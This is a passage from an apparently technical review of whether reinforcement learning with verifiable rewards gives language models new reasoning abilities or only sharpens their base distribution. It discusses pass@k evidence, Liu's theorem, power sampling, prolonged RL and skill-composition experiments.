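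A's average reward over the benchmark is 0.7, and B's is 0.3. A tilt of strength 5 multiplies A's weight by e^3.5, about 33.1, and B's by e^1.5, about 4.5. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.92 and 0.08.

| Attempts (k) | Before the tilt, pass@k | After the tilt, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

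On B's three problems, the success rate per attempt falls from 0.40 to 0.08. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the tilted model still fails to solve it about a quarter of the time, whereas the base model almost never fails. Strategy B lost weight because A was right more often across the benchmark and the two weights must sum to 1, even though no step penalised B for a correct answer.

If the model had separate weights for each problem, the same tilt of strength 5 would raise the success rate on both groups of problems. On B's problems, where B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0, the rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.99. On A's problems, it would rise from 0.60 to above 0.99. Pass@1 would end at 0.99 rather than 0.67. The loss in the table therefore comes entirely from the two groups sharing one set of weights.

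### The no-free-lunch theorem

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalises this kind of example. Liu simplifies training by assuming a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. On every attempt the model draws one strategy, using the same weights for every problem, and training shifts those weights towards strategies with higher average success rates. This rule describes an idealised algorithm exactly, and GRPO stayed very close to it in Liu's simulations.

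The proof's main premise is exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of problems. The weights sum to 1, so raising one strategy's weight lowers another's, and the model then succeeds less often on the problems that only the second strategy can solve. Every update that raises pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

Liu also gives the exact condition under which every gain on one problem requires a loss on another. It must be possible to assign each problem a positive value so that all strategies have the same total. In the example above, we can assign 3 to each of A's problems and 7 to each of B's, because A's total is then 7 × 3 and B's is 3 × 7. However the model shifts weight between A and B, its total stays at 21, so it can't gain on one problem without losing on another.

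The premise can be relaxed a little. With five strategies, for instance, it is enough that each has some problems that it solves at least 80% of the time and that each of the others solves less than 10% of the time. But it is not enough for each strategy to be merely the best at something, as one of Liu's counterexamples shows:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
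| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is the best on one problem, but a model that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for 40% can switch entirely to strategy 3 without doing worse on any problem. Its success rate stays at 0.96 on problem 1, rises from 0.94 to 0.96 on problem 2 and doubles on problem 3. A good general strategy can therefore replace specialised ones, so whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how specialised the model's methods are, which nobody has measured.

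A loss on some problem is not enough to produce a crossover in the benchmark average, so Liu adds a premise called fine coverage, under which only strategies with an average success rate below the base model's pass@1 can solve the base model's hardest problems. Those strategies lose weight under any tilt, so the lowest success rate on the benchmark falls. At large k, both models nearly always solve the easier problems and the score depends almost entirely on the hardest ones, so the trained model eventually falls behind. The two-strategy example meets this condition because B's average success rate of 0.3 is below the base model's pass@1 of 0.54.

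The outcome can be different if the generally successful strategy also covers the hardest problem. Suppose A solves one of its 7 problems only 10% of the time, and everything else is unchanged. The same tilt now raises pass@1 from 0.49 to 0.57 and lowers pass@16 from 0.96 to 0.94. By 64 attempts, however, the tilted model is slightly ahead again, because it has improved on the hardest problem. It solves B's problems less often than the base model does, but the base model has no advantage at very large k.

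The formal argument has a flaw here. In the appendix, Liu assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, however small. Fine coverage would then require every strategy to be below average, which is impossible. The proof of a forced crossover therefore works only if some chances are exactly zero, which they aren't in language models. The conclusion probably still holds when those chances are close to zero. If A had a 1% chance of solving each of B's problems, the success rate on those problems would still fall from about 0.41 to 0.09.

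Liu also proves the general version of the separate-weights result: if each problem had its own independent policy, ideal training would never lower any problem's success rate. (With small groups of rollouts, temporary drops can still occur.)

This result points to a weakness in applying the theorem to real models. A language model's choice of method can depend on the problem, so if training teaches it to distinguish the problems that call for B, it can use A and B in the right places and improve on both kinds of problem. Real models lie somewhere between fully shared and fully separate weights, and the size of the loss depends on how much is shared. Yang's finding that problems that start out equally hard can differ greatly in difficulty after training is consistent with this, since they may rely on different strategies.

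A more basic objection is that Liu holds the list of strategies and their success rates fixed, so training can only redistribute attempts among existing methods. Liu's conclusion that "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows from these assumptions. The model therefore cannot show that training never creates a new strategy or makes an old one work on more problems. A modest improvement of that kind would reverse the loss in the example. If A came to solve B's problems half the time, the success rate on those problems after the tilt would be 0.54, above the original 0.40.

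The theorem is best read as an account of how a loss can arise if training only reallocates attempts. Liu trained no language model and compared the theory only with published pass@k curves for Qwen2.5-7B. Those curves cross once on one benchmark and not at all on another within 256 attempts. Both patterns are consistent with the theory, but also with many other theories.

### Sharpening without training

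If a trained model is just a sharper version of its base model, sampling more sharply from the base model should give the same results without training or rewards. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Talwar and colleagues show that this "power distribution" is also a tilt, with the base model's own log-probability for the answer as the reward. Unlike RLVR, which favours correct answers, it therefore favours likely ones.

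Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because temperature acts on one token at a time and ignores what comes later. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. At temperature 0.5, the openings have weights 0.4² and 0.6², so the model picks the first 31% of the time. Under the power distribution with α = 2, the weights are 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so the first opening has a 57% chance because it leads to the single most likely answer.

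Nobody can compute the rescaling factor, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid computing it by using Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard technique that needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Their procedure builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each new block, it repeats the following steps 10 times.

1. Pick a random position in the text so far.
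2. Let the base model rewrite everything from that position on.
3. Compare the probabilities of the old and new versions, correcting for how likely each was to be proposed.
4. Keep the new version if it comes out ahead. Otherwise, keep it only with a probability that depends on how far behind it is.

No step checks whether the answer is right. The accuracies on MATH-500, with one final answer per problem, were as follows.

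| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature (0.25) | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's improvement over ordinary sampling, and a low temperature alone recovered more than half. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models, but this result is less impressive because the GRPO models had trained on math. GRPO also worked poorly on the Phi model, barely improving its MATH-500 score and making it worse at code.

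Power sampling did not produce a crossover in these tests. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1, and higher than the base model's until the two met at large k. So sharpening, at least as Karan and Du implemented it, can raise pass@1 without the loss of coverage that often follows reinforcement learning.

Power sampling generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of average length (679 tokens). With the same block size, this multiple grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so long chains of thought take far more compute. Training requires extra compute only once, while power sampling requires it for every answer.

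Later methods are more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks ahead at possible continuations instead of repeatedly rewriting the answer, and reports 75.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is most uncertain about its next token.

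However, these methods probably don't sample from the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues found that the procedures mostly keep whichever candidates have the highest probability, almost regardless of α. Their much simpler method runs 16 samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most likely and copies them. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

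They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, but the base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. Pass@k fell as α increased, although mild sharpening with α = 1.5 raised it at large k.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares two rewards under the same reinforcement learning procedure, one for correct answers and one for answers to which the base model assigns high probability. With the correctness reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 58.3% on MATH-500 to 66.9% by the end of training. With the likelihood reward, it rose to 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%. The paper explains the collapse by noting that every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the likeliest complete answers tend to be short. In the other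 runs with the likelihood reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the problem was the choice of reward rather than a failure to optimise it.

Power sampling without training did nearly as well on that test, at 65.8%. On two harder contests, AIME and HMMT (a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT), Mittal and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, while training on correct answers raised both accuracy and pass@k. The Qwen3 model had already been through post-training, so perhaps it had little left to sharpen.

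*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) started from pretrained models, so that excuse doesn't apply to its experiment. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three of these models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by about 13. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results comes from the baseline, which was sampled at temperature 0.6 and was therefore already somewhat sharpened. Power sampling also didn't improve coverage for Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 400 of the 500 problems within 8 power samples and 408 within 8 ordinary ones.

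On AIME 2024, the same model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling failed to improve the score partly because of the sampler itself, as the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. But a method that only favours likely answers will also favour a wrong answer when it is the most likely one, which is often the case on hard problems.

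Zhang and colleagues then tested which of the trained model's word choices improve accuracy. They let the base model write each answer, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. When they kept that opening but inserted the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so committing to the base model's first choice explains a small part of the gain.

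The inserted tokens only have to differ from the base model's first choice, and ordinary sampling from that model may sometimes produce them. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that training just amplifies what the base model finds likeliest, but it leaves open whether training adds solutions that the base model could not produce. It also suggests that much of the accuracy gain does not depend on the loss of variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed procedure solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

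## The view that training adds new abilities

Training could add new abilities even if Yue and colleagues' measurements are correct. They mostly tested fairly short training runs on math problems, with algorithms that teach the model nothing from a problem it never solves. Other researchers have changed these conditions, and several report trained models that solve problems their base models could not solve in the same number of attempts.

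### Longer training

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the argument that most runs stop after a few hundred steps, before the model has had time to find new ways of reasoning. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, pass@256 kept falling between steps 150 and 450, which seems to suggest that longer training is a poor way to extend a model's abilities, but that run used only 2,000 problems.

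Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project tested this. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought, using about 16,000 GPU-hours and 136,000 problems. These were 40,000 math problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 tests of following instructions. The math and science rewards were all or nothing, while the others gave partial credit.

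The team sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.2 to keep them varied over such a long run. At 0.6, reward and AIME accuracy got worse early in training. They also raised the upper edge of the clipping band to 1.4, filtered out unanimous groups, and added a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

In a long training run, the penalty eventually holds back improvement, because it grows as the model improves and moves further from the reference copy. The team therefore replaced the reference copy with the current model from time to time and restarted the optimizer, the part of the software that turns rewards into weight changes.

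The ideal update from the previous section shows how such resets could make a very rare correct answer common. If a fixed reference copy limits training to multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 9, a success rate of 0.001 can rise only to about 0.009. After a reset, the same limit applies from the new starting point, so the rate can reach about 0.075 after one reset and about 0.42 after two.

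The team trained the model in eight runs and changed the setup between them. They added the instruction-following tasks in the third run, penalised answers that never ended in the fourth and fifth, and doubled the number of rollouts in the sixth and seventh. They decided when to intervene by watching a validation set that included parts of AIME 2024 and several other benchmarks they later reported scores on, so those scores may be slightly too high.

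Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on math, 13.9 on code, 18.1 on instruction following, 25.1 on science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The evidence that training expands what a model can do also comes mainly from puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended the model's reach on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. Wu and colleagues' counts partly support this, since ProRL kept its lead on three puzzle tasks but lost more problems than it gained overall.

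A base model's score is also easiest to misread on puzzles. The prompts asked for the answer between a pair of tags, but the base model kept putting it in a box, as it would for a math problem, and scored badly even on simple arithmetic. A model that always uses the wrong format will score zero with any number of attempts. If a base model fails at every k, we therefore have to read its answers to tell whether it lacks the ability or only the format. On the harder puzzle categories, such as games, *Scaling Up RL* reports that the trained model often failed to make meaningful progress. The paper attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, which is roughly what we would expect under the sharpening view.

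The second version of ProRL's model also stopped improving, after 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training it, once with the usual 16 rollouts per problem and once with 512.

| Continued training | Rollouts per problem | Hours | Math | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 535 more steps | 16 | 133.8 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
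| 134 more steps | 512 | 122.8 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 191 more steps | 512 | 173.8 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The larger groups probably helped because a correct solution with probability 0.001 appears in about 40% of them, so rare solutions lose less probability to common ones. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks as the group grows, and in their simulation it disappeared with large enough groups.

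The proof considers a single update on a single problem, so it leaves out the competition between problems that share one set of weights. The experiment shows that ProRL's plateau was not a fixed limit, but it measured only pass@1, so the 1.3-point gain on math could come entirely from problems that the model already solved sometimes.

### Updates that cannot add coverage

Longer runs and larger groups still depend on the model sometimes finding a correct answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the updates do after the model finds one.

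Suppose that 1 rollout out of 8 is correct. The estimated success rate is 0.125, so the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 in 10^15. The single success may have been lucky, but if we treat all success rates as equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 is still 99.9%. More training on this problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining, and by this standard most updates in an ordinary run are overtraining from the first epoch (one pass through the training problems).

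They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, with 8 rollouts per problem. By the end, problems with 7 or 8 correct rollouts made up 64.3% of the training, up from 16.0%. Over the last three-quarters of the run, from epoch 5 onwards, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. It stayed near 72% on MATH-500, and pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose on average from 37.3% to 37.7%. Coverage on those two benchmarks, measured by pass@256, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

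This reasoning has a gap, because the calculation concerns the problem the model is training on, while pass@256 was falling on other problems. Practice on an easy problem could in principle help with a hard one. Chen and colleagues tested this by training separate models, each only on problems with exactly 0, 1, 4 or 8 correct rollouts out of 8. On the harder benchmarks, the model trained on problems with no correct rollouts finished with a higher pass@256 than the base model. Training only on problems with more correct rollouts tended to produce progressively larger declines.

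This experiment could not have used plain GRPO, because a group in which every rollout is wrong gives it no learning signal. Chen and colleagues used an algorithm that gives wrong rollouts a negative advantage even in such a group. This makes those rollouts less likely and everything the model did not sample more likely.

For example, suppose the sampled wrong answers have a combined probability of 0.60, other wrong answers 0.39 and the correct answer 0.01. Halving the weight of the sampled answers and rescaling raises the correct answer to about 0.014 and the other wrong answers to 0.56. The model is now less likely to repeat the sampled mistakes, but most of the freed probability has gone to other wrong answers. Repeating the process may eventually lead to the correct answer.

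Here too, the model could already solve many of these problems occasionally. A model with a 2% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 85% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the problems with no correct rollouts include both problems like these and problems the model could not solve. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects coverage, but weaker evidence that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not.

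They found more direct evidence by tracking individual problems through the ordinary run. On Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, the base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR expands what the model can solve, but that larger losses hide the gains.

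The evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains, some of which may be due to luck. If a model's success rate on a problem hasn't changed, and two rounds of 256 attempts produce a single correct answer, that answer is equally likely to fall in either round. Five correct answers would all fall in the second round only about 3% of the time. Just 3 of the 38 problems gained by epoch 20 had five or more correct answers, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more under the base model.

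Chen and colleagues used this analysis to build a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It weights each problem by how much that problem could still add to coverage, and skips any problem that the model solves in at least half of its rollouts. The table compares the method with REINFORCE, a simple standard algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base model, pass@1 | Gating, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | Gating, pass@256 |
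|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Gating raises pass@1 without reducing coverage, so reinforcement learning does not have to cause the crossover. However, pass@256 is almost identical to the base model's on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it is ten points higher, but that is a difference of three problems in a single training run.

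### A curriculum with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. A curriculum is a plan for which problems to train on and when. The one in this paper has three rounds, each with these steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, three times over. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took.
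2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts or not at all. The model learns to reproduce these solutions.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty. If too many problems remain unsolved, the range includes easier ones.

The easier problems in the third step give the model something to learn from because their groups contain both correct and wrong rollouts, and what it learns may carry over to harder problems. On the hardest problems, though, the initial improvement comes from the teacher's solutions.

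Cai and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Compared with the base models, their curriculum method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where pass@256 was 73.6% for the base model, 55.4% after ordinary RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum. Across the three benchmarks, the curriculum-trained version of this model solved 90 of the 170 problems it had failed before training, but failed 21 it had previously solved.

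There are several reasons to discount these figures. The paper gives two different values for some scores, and using the lower ones reduces the average gain to about 7.8 points. The base models also scored surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B got 17.7% on MATH-500 with one attempt, whereas Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model. Many correct solutions may have been in the wrong format or cut off before the end, and the teacher's instructions required a final answer in a box. For some of the "newly solved" problems, the model may therefore have learned only to present its answer properly.

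The more basic difficulty is that the full method uses a teacher, and everyone in this debate accepts that a model can learn new solutions from a stronger one. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the base model and ordinary RLVR, but they don't test a version without the teacher or one that stops after training on the teacher's solutions. The results suggest that very few outside examples can be enough for reinforcement learning to start making progress on hard problems. They don't show that easier problems alone would have been enough.

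### Learning a procedure the base model lacks

Sun and colleagues managed without a teacher. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of programming tasks. Each family is generated from a template, so all its problems need much the same method. The most useful part of DELTA comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape each one carries. The researchers rewrote the game in a programming language they invented and made new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

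In one family, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300, with 95% confidence. After training on 742 other problems from the family, it solved all 100.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress on this family because every rollout failed. The researchers therefore started with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose quickly, then stalled after about 100 steps. Almost no programs were fully correct, but this training had made an occasional success possible. When the researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

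This is the clearest case in these studies of reinforcement learning adding a new ability. Contamination can't explain it, and no stronger model supplied solutions. The success rate also rose more than four-thousandfold, far more than resampling could produce. A sceptic could still say that the base model gave the right program some tiny probability, but then the sharpening view no longer predicts anything about which problems training can make solvable.

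The model learned something fairly narrow. All the problems in the family share a method, so the model may have gone from 0% to 100% by discovering a single procedure. Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task, in which models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models solved harder versions and problems that combined features they had practised separately, though less well as complexity grew. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

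Math also lacks DELTA's main advantage, which is that a nearly correct program earns partial credit for passing most of its tests. A nearly correct solution to an AIME problem usually ends in a wrong integer and earns nothing. Grading the intermediate steps would provide partial credit, but doing so reliably is expensive.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model might also gain an ability by combining abilities it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with functions that transform strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, then f("abc") is "cba" and g(f("abc")) is "dcb". The researchers first made sure the model knew the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them.

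The model learned to do so, and the skill carried over to a second kind of task, where it knew the basic operations but had never been trained with reinforcement learning to combine them. Training it to predict the next token on the same data had neither effect. In a comment on the paper, the researchers add that as attempts increase, the pass@k gap between the trained and base models may shrink on easy problems but widens on hard ones, which is the reverse of a crossover.

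A widening gap can arise because improvements at each step multiply over a long chain. Suppose a base model gets each step right with probability 0.3. It completes an eight-step chain about once in 15,000 attempts, so its pass@100 is below 1%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model completes 43% of the chains. It is accurate to call this sharpening of single steps, which the model could already do three times out of ten, and also to call it expansion in practice, since the base model almost never completed the whole chain. The difference between the two descriptions grows with the length of the problem.

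Other experiments with artificial tasks point the same way.

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of reaching a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Reinforcement learning alone led to success with more numbers than in training and with expressions of new shapes, though some shapes stayed difficult.
- *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small model whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. After training with a reward only for the final answer, it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

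But reinforcement learning does not always teach models to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). The model learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning if its earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Reinforcement learning produced no improvement when the model had seen only the separate parts. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

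*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar result with strings. On chains of four functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total. When the chains used only functions that keep the string's length unchanged, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning.

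These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning can make the skill reliable and extend it to longer chains, but only after the model completes a few chains by itself. The choice of training problems also matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too, but training on those skills alone was not enough for the combined tasks.

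Researchers can control what a model knows before it trains on an artificial task, which lets them show that reinforcement learning can create a skill that was absent or extremely rare. These experiments don't show how often this happens in math, where the base model's training data already covers most standard techniques and many combinations of them. A string puzzle also specifies which functions to apply and in what order, while the hard part of a competition problem is often working out which techniques are relevant.

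The evidence closer to math gives this view less support. *OMEGA* (2025) generated math problems from templates and trained models on each skill in a pair separately. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Composition-RL* (2026) had more success by training on the combinations themselves. It joined existing problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original problems. With 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models trained on pairs were more reliable on longer chains, but not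 whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

### Using tools over several steps

When a model can search for information or run programs, its success depends on more than the number of attempts. For example, to find the nationality of a certain film's director, the model must first find out who the director is and then search for that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, it will usually fail, however many attempts it makes.

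Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds of tool use. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained two versions on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They trained one version using GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and the other to reproduce 200 worked examples built from the dataset's notes on which facts support each answer. The search tool looked through ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt for the two HotPotQA types.

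| Question type | Base model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Gained by RL over base | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 problems, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the base model is slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% against the trained model's 33.5%. The trained model overtakes it at around four attempts and leads by four percentage points at 64. Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in the opposite direction. With supervised training, the model gained three of these questions and lost seven.

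These results rest on few questions. If each of the six questions whose outcome changed were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison with supervised training gives somewhat stronger evidence. On the dependent searches, the reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the supervised model missed, while the supervised model solved one that the reinforcement learning model missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

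That comparison seems to contradict the distillation results, in which models learned more from a teacher's solutions than from their own attempts. The examples may explain the difference. Those teachers wrote long, varied solutions, while these 200 examples followed the dataset's notes and taught the model a narrow routine. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model produced about 40 different sequences of searches on average and the reinforcement learning model about 45, but the supervised model produced only about 15. The experiment shows that supervised training on a small, uniform set of examples can reduce coverage, but not that supervised training in general is worse for tool use.

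Zhai and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning model, like the base model, gained little from more than two rounds of searching. The base model could predict the trained model's search terms fairly well, but its reasoning about the retrieved paragraphs less well. They conclude that training shifted the model towards strategies it already had, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". So even the paper's own explanation of the expansion is a kind of sharpening, in which the model solves a few more questions within 64 attempts by making better use of methods it already knew.

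### Larger models and new theorems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *Composition-RL* includes models with up to 30 billion but does not report pass@k before and after training. Yue and colleagues' preliminary test of the larger Magistral Medium supported the sharpening view, but it covered only one pair of models. Repeating the comparison on a leading commercial model requires access to the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely provide.

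In 2026, the largest AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems must do more than repeat what they have read. But a finished proof reflects pretraining, reinforcement learning and search all at once, so such comparisons are still needed to find out which of them produced the new ability.

Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof of an open theorem. With ten million attempts and a program that checks proofs, it will almost certainly find one without reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to one in a thousand, ten thousand attempts are enough. The public sees the same result in both cases. The search may also be more elaborate than independent attempts, using programs that divide the problem into lemmas and feed useful partial results back to the model.

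Reinforcement learning may contribute a good deal to long proofs. If a proof has 200 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it completes the proof about 7 times in 10 billion attempts. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. An improvement in reliability that looks modest on short problems can therefore let the model complete a long proof that it could not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts.

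But better pretraining could also make each step more reliable, and so could a search procedure that checks every lemma before moving on. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the same model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

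## What one correct answer in many attempts shows

A pass@k comparison counts a problem as solved if at least one of hundreds of attempts ends in the right answer. The two sides disagree about what such a success shows, partly because they mean different things by "can solve" and partly because a model can reach the right answer by luck.

### Three meanings of "can solve"

In the loosest sense, a model can solve a problem if it has any chance of doing so, however many attempts that takes. Zhai and colleagues use this sense to define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems for which pass@k tends to a value above zero as k grows without limit, with a fixed number of tool rounds per attempt. In their terms, training achieves "capability expansion" if the trained model's set contains at least one problem that the base model's set lacks. It achieves "efficiency improvement" on a problem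 if both models can solve it and the trained model has the higher pass@1.

Taken literally, these definitions have the same problem as the support argument. A base model's success rate is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every gain counts as an efficiency improvement.

In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues instead counted a problem as solvable if the model got it right at least once in 64 attempts. This is the second meaning, success within a stated number of attempts, and most of the debate relies on it. If a model rarely gets a problem right, chance can decide whether the problem counts as solvable. That probably explains why their trained model gained three MATH-500 problems and lost three others, although it was trained only on search questions.

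The third meaning is that the model solves the problem reliably, so a user can expect a correct answer on the first attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) measures this with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the model's success rate is at least τ.

A change in success rate can count as expansion under one meaning but not another. In the table below, the budget is 100 attempts, and "reliably" means a success rate of at least 0.8.

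| Success rate before and after training | Any chance above zero | Within 100 attempts | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 → 0.9 | No change | No change | Expansion |
| 0.00001 → 0.05 | No change | Expansion | No change |
| 0.05 → 0.0005 | No change | Loss | No change |

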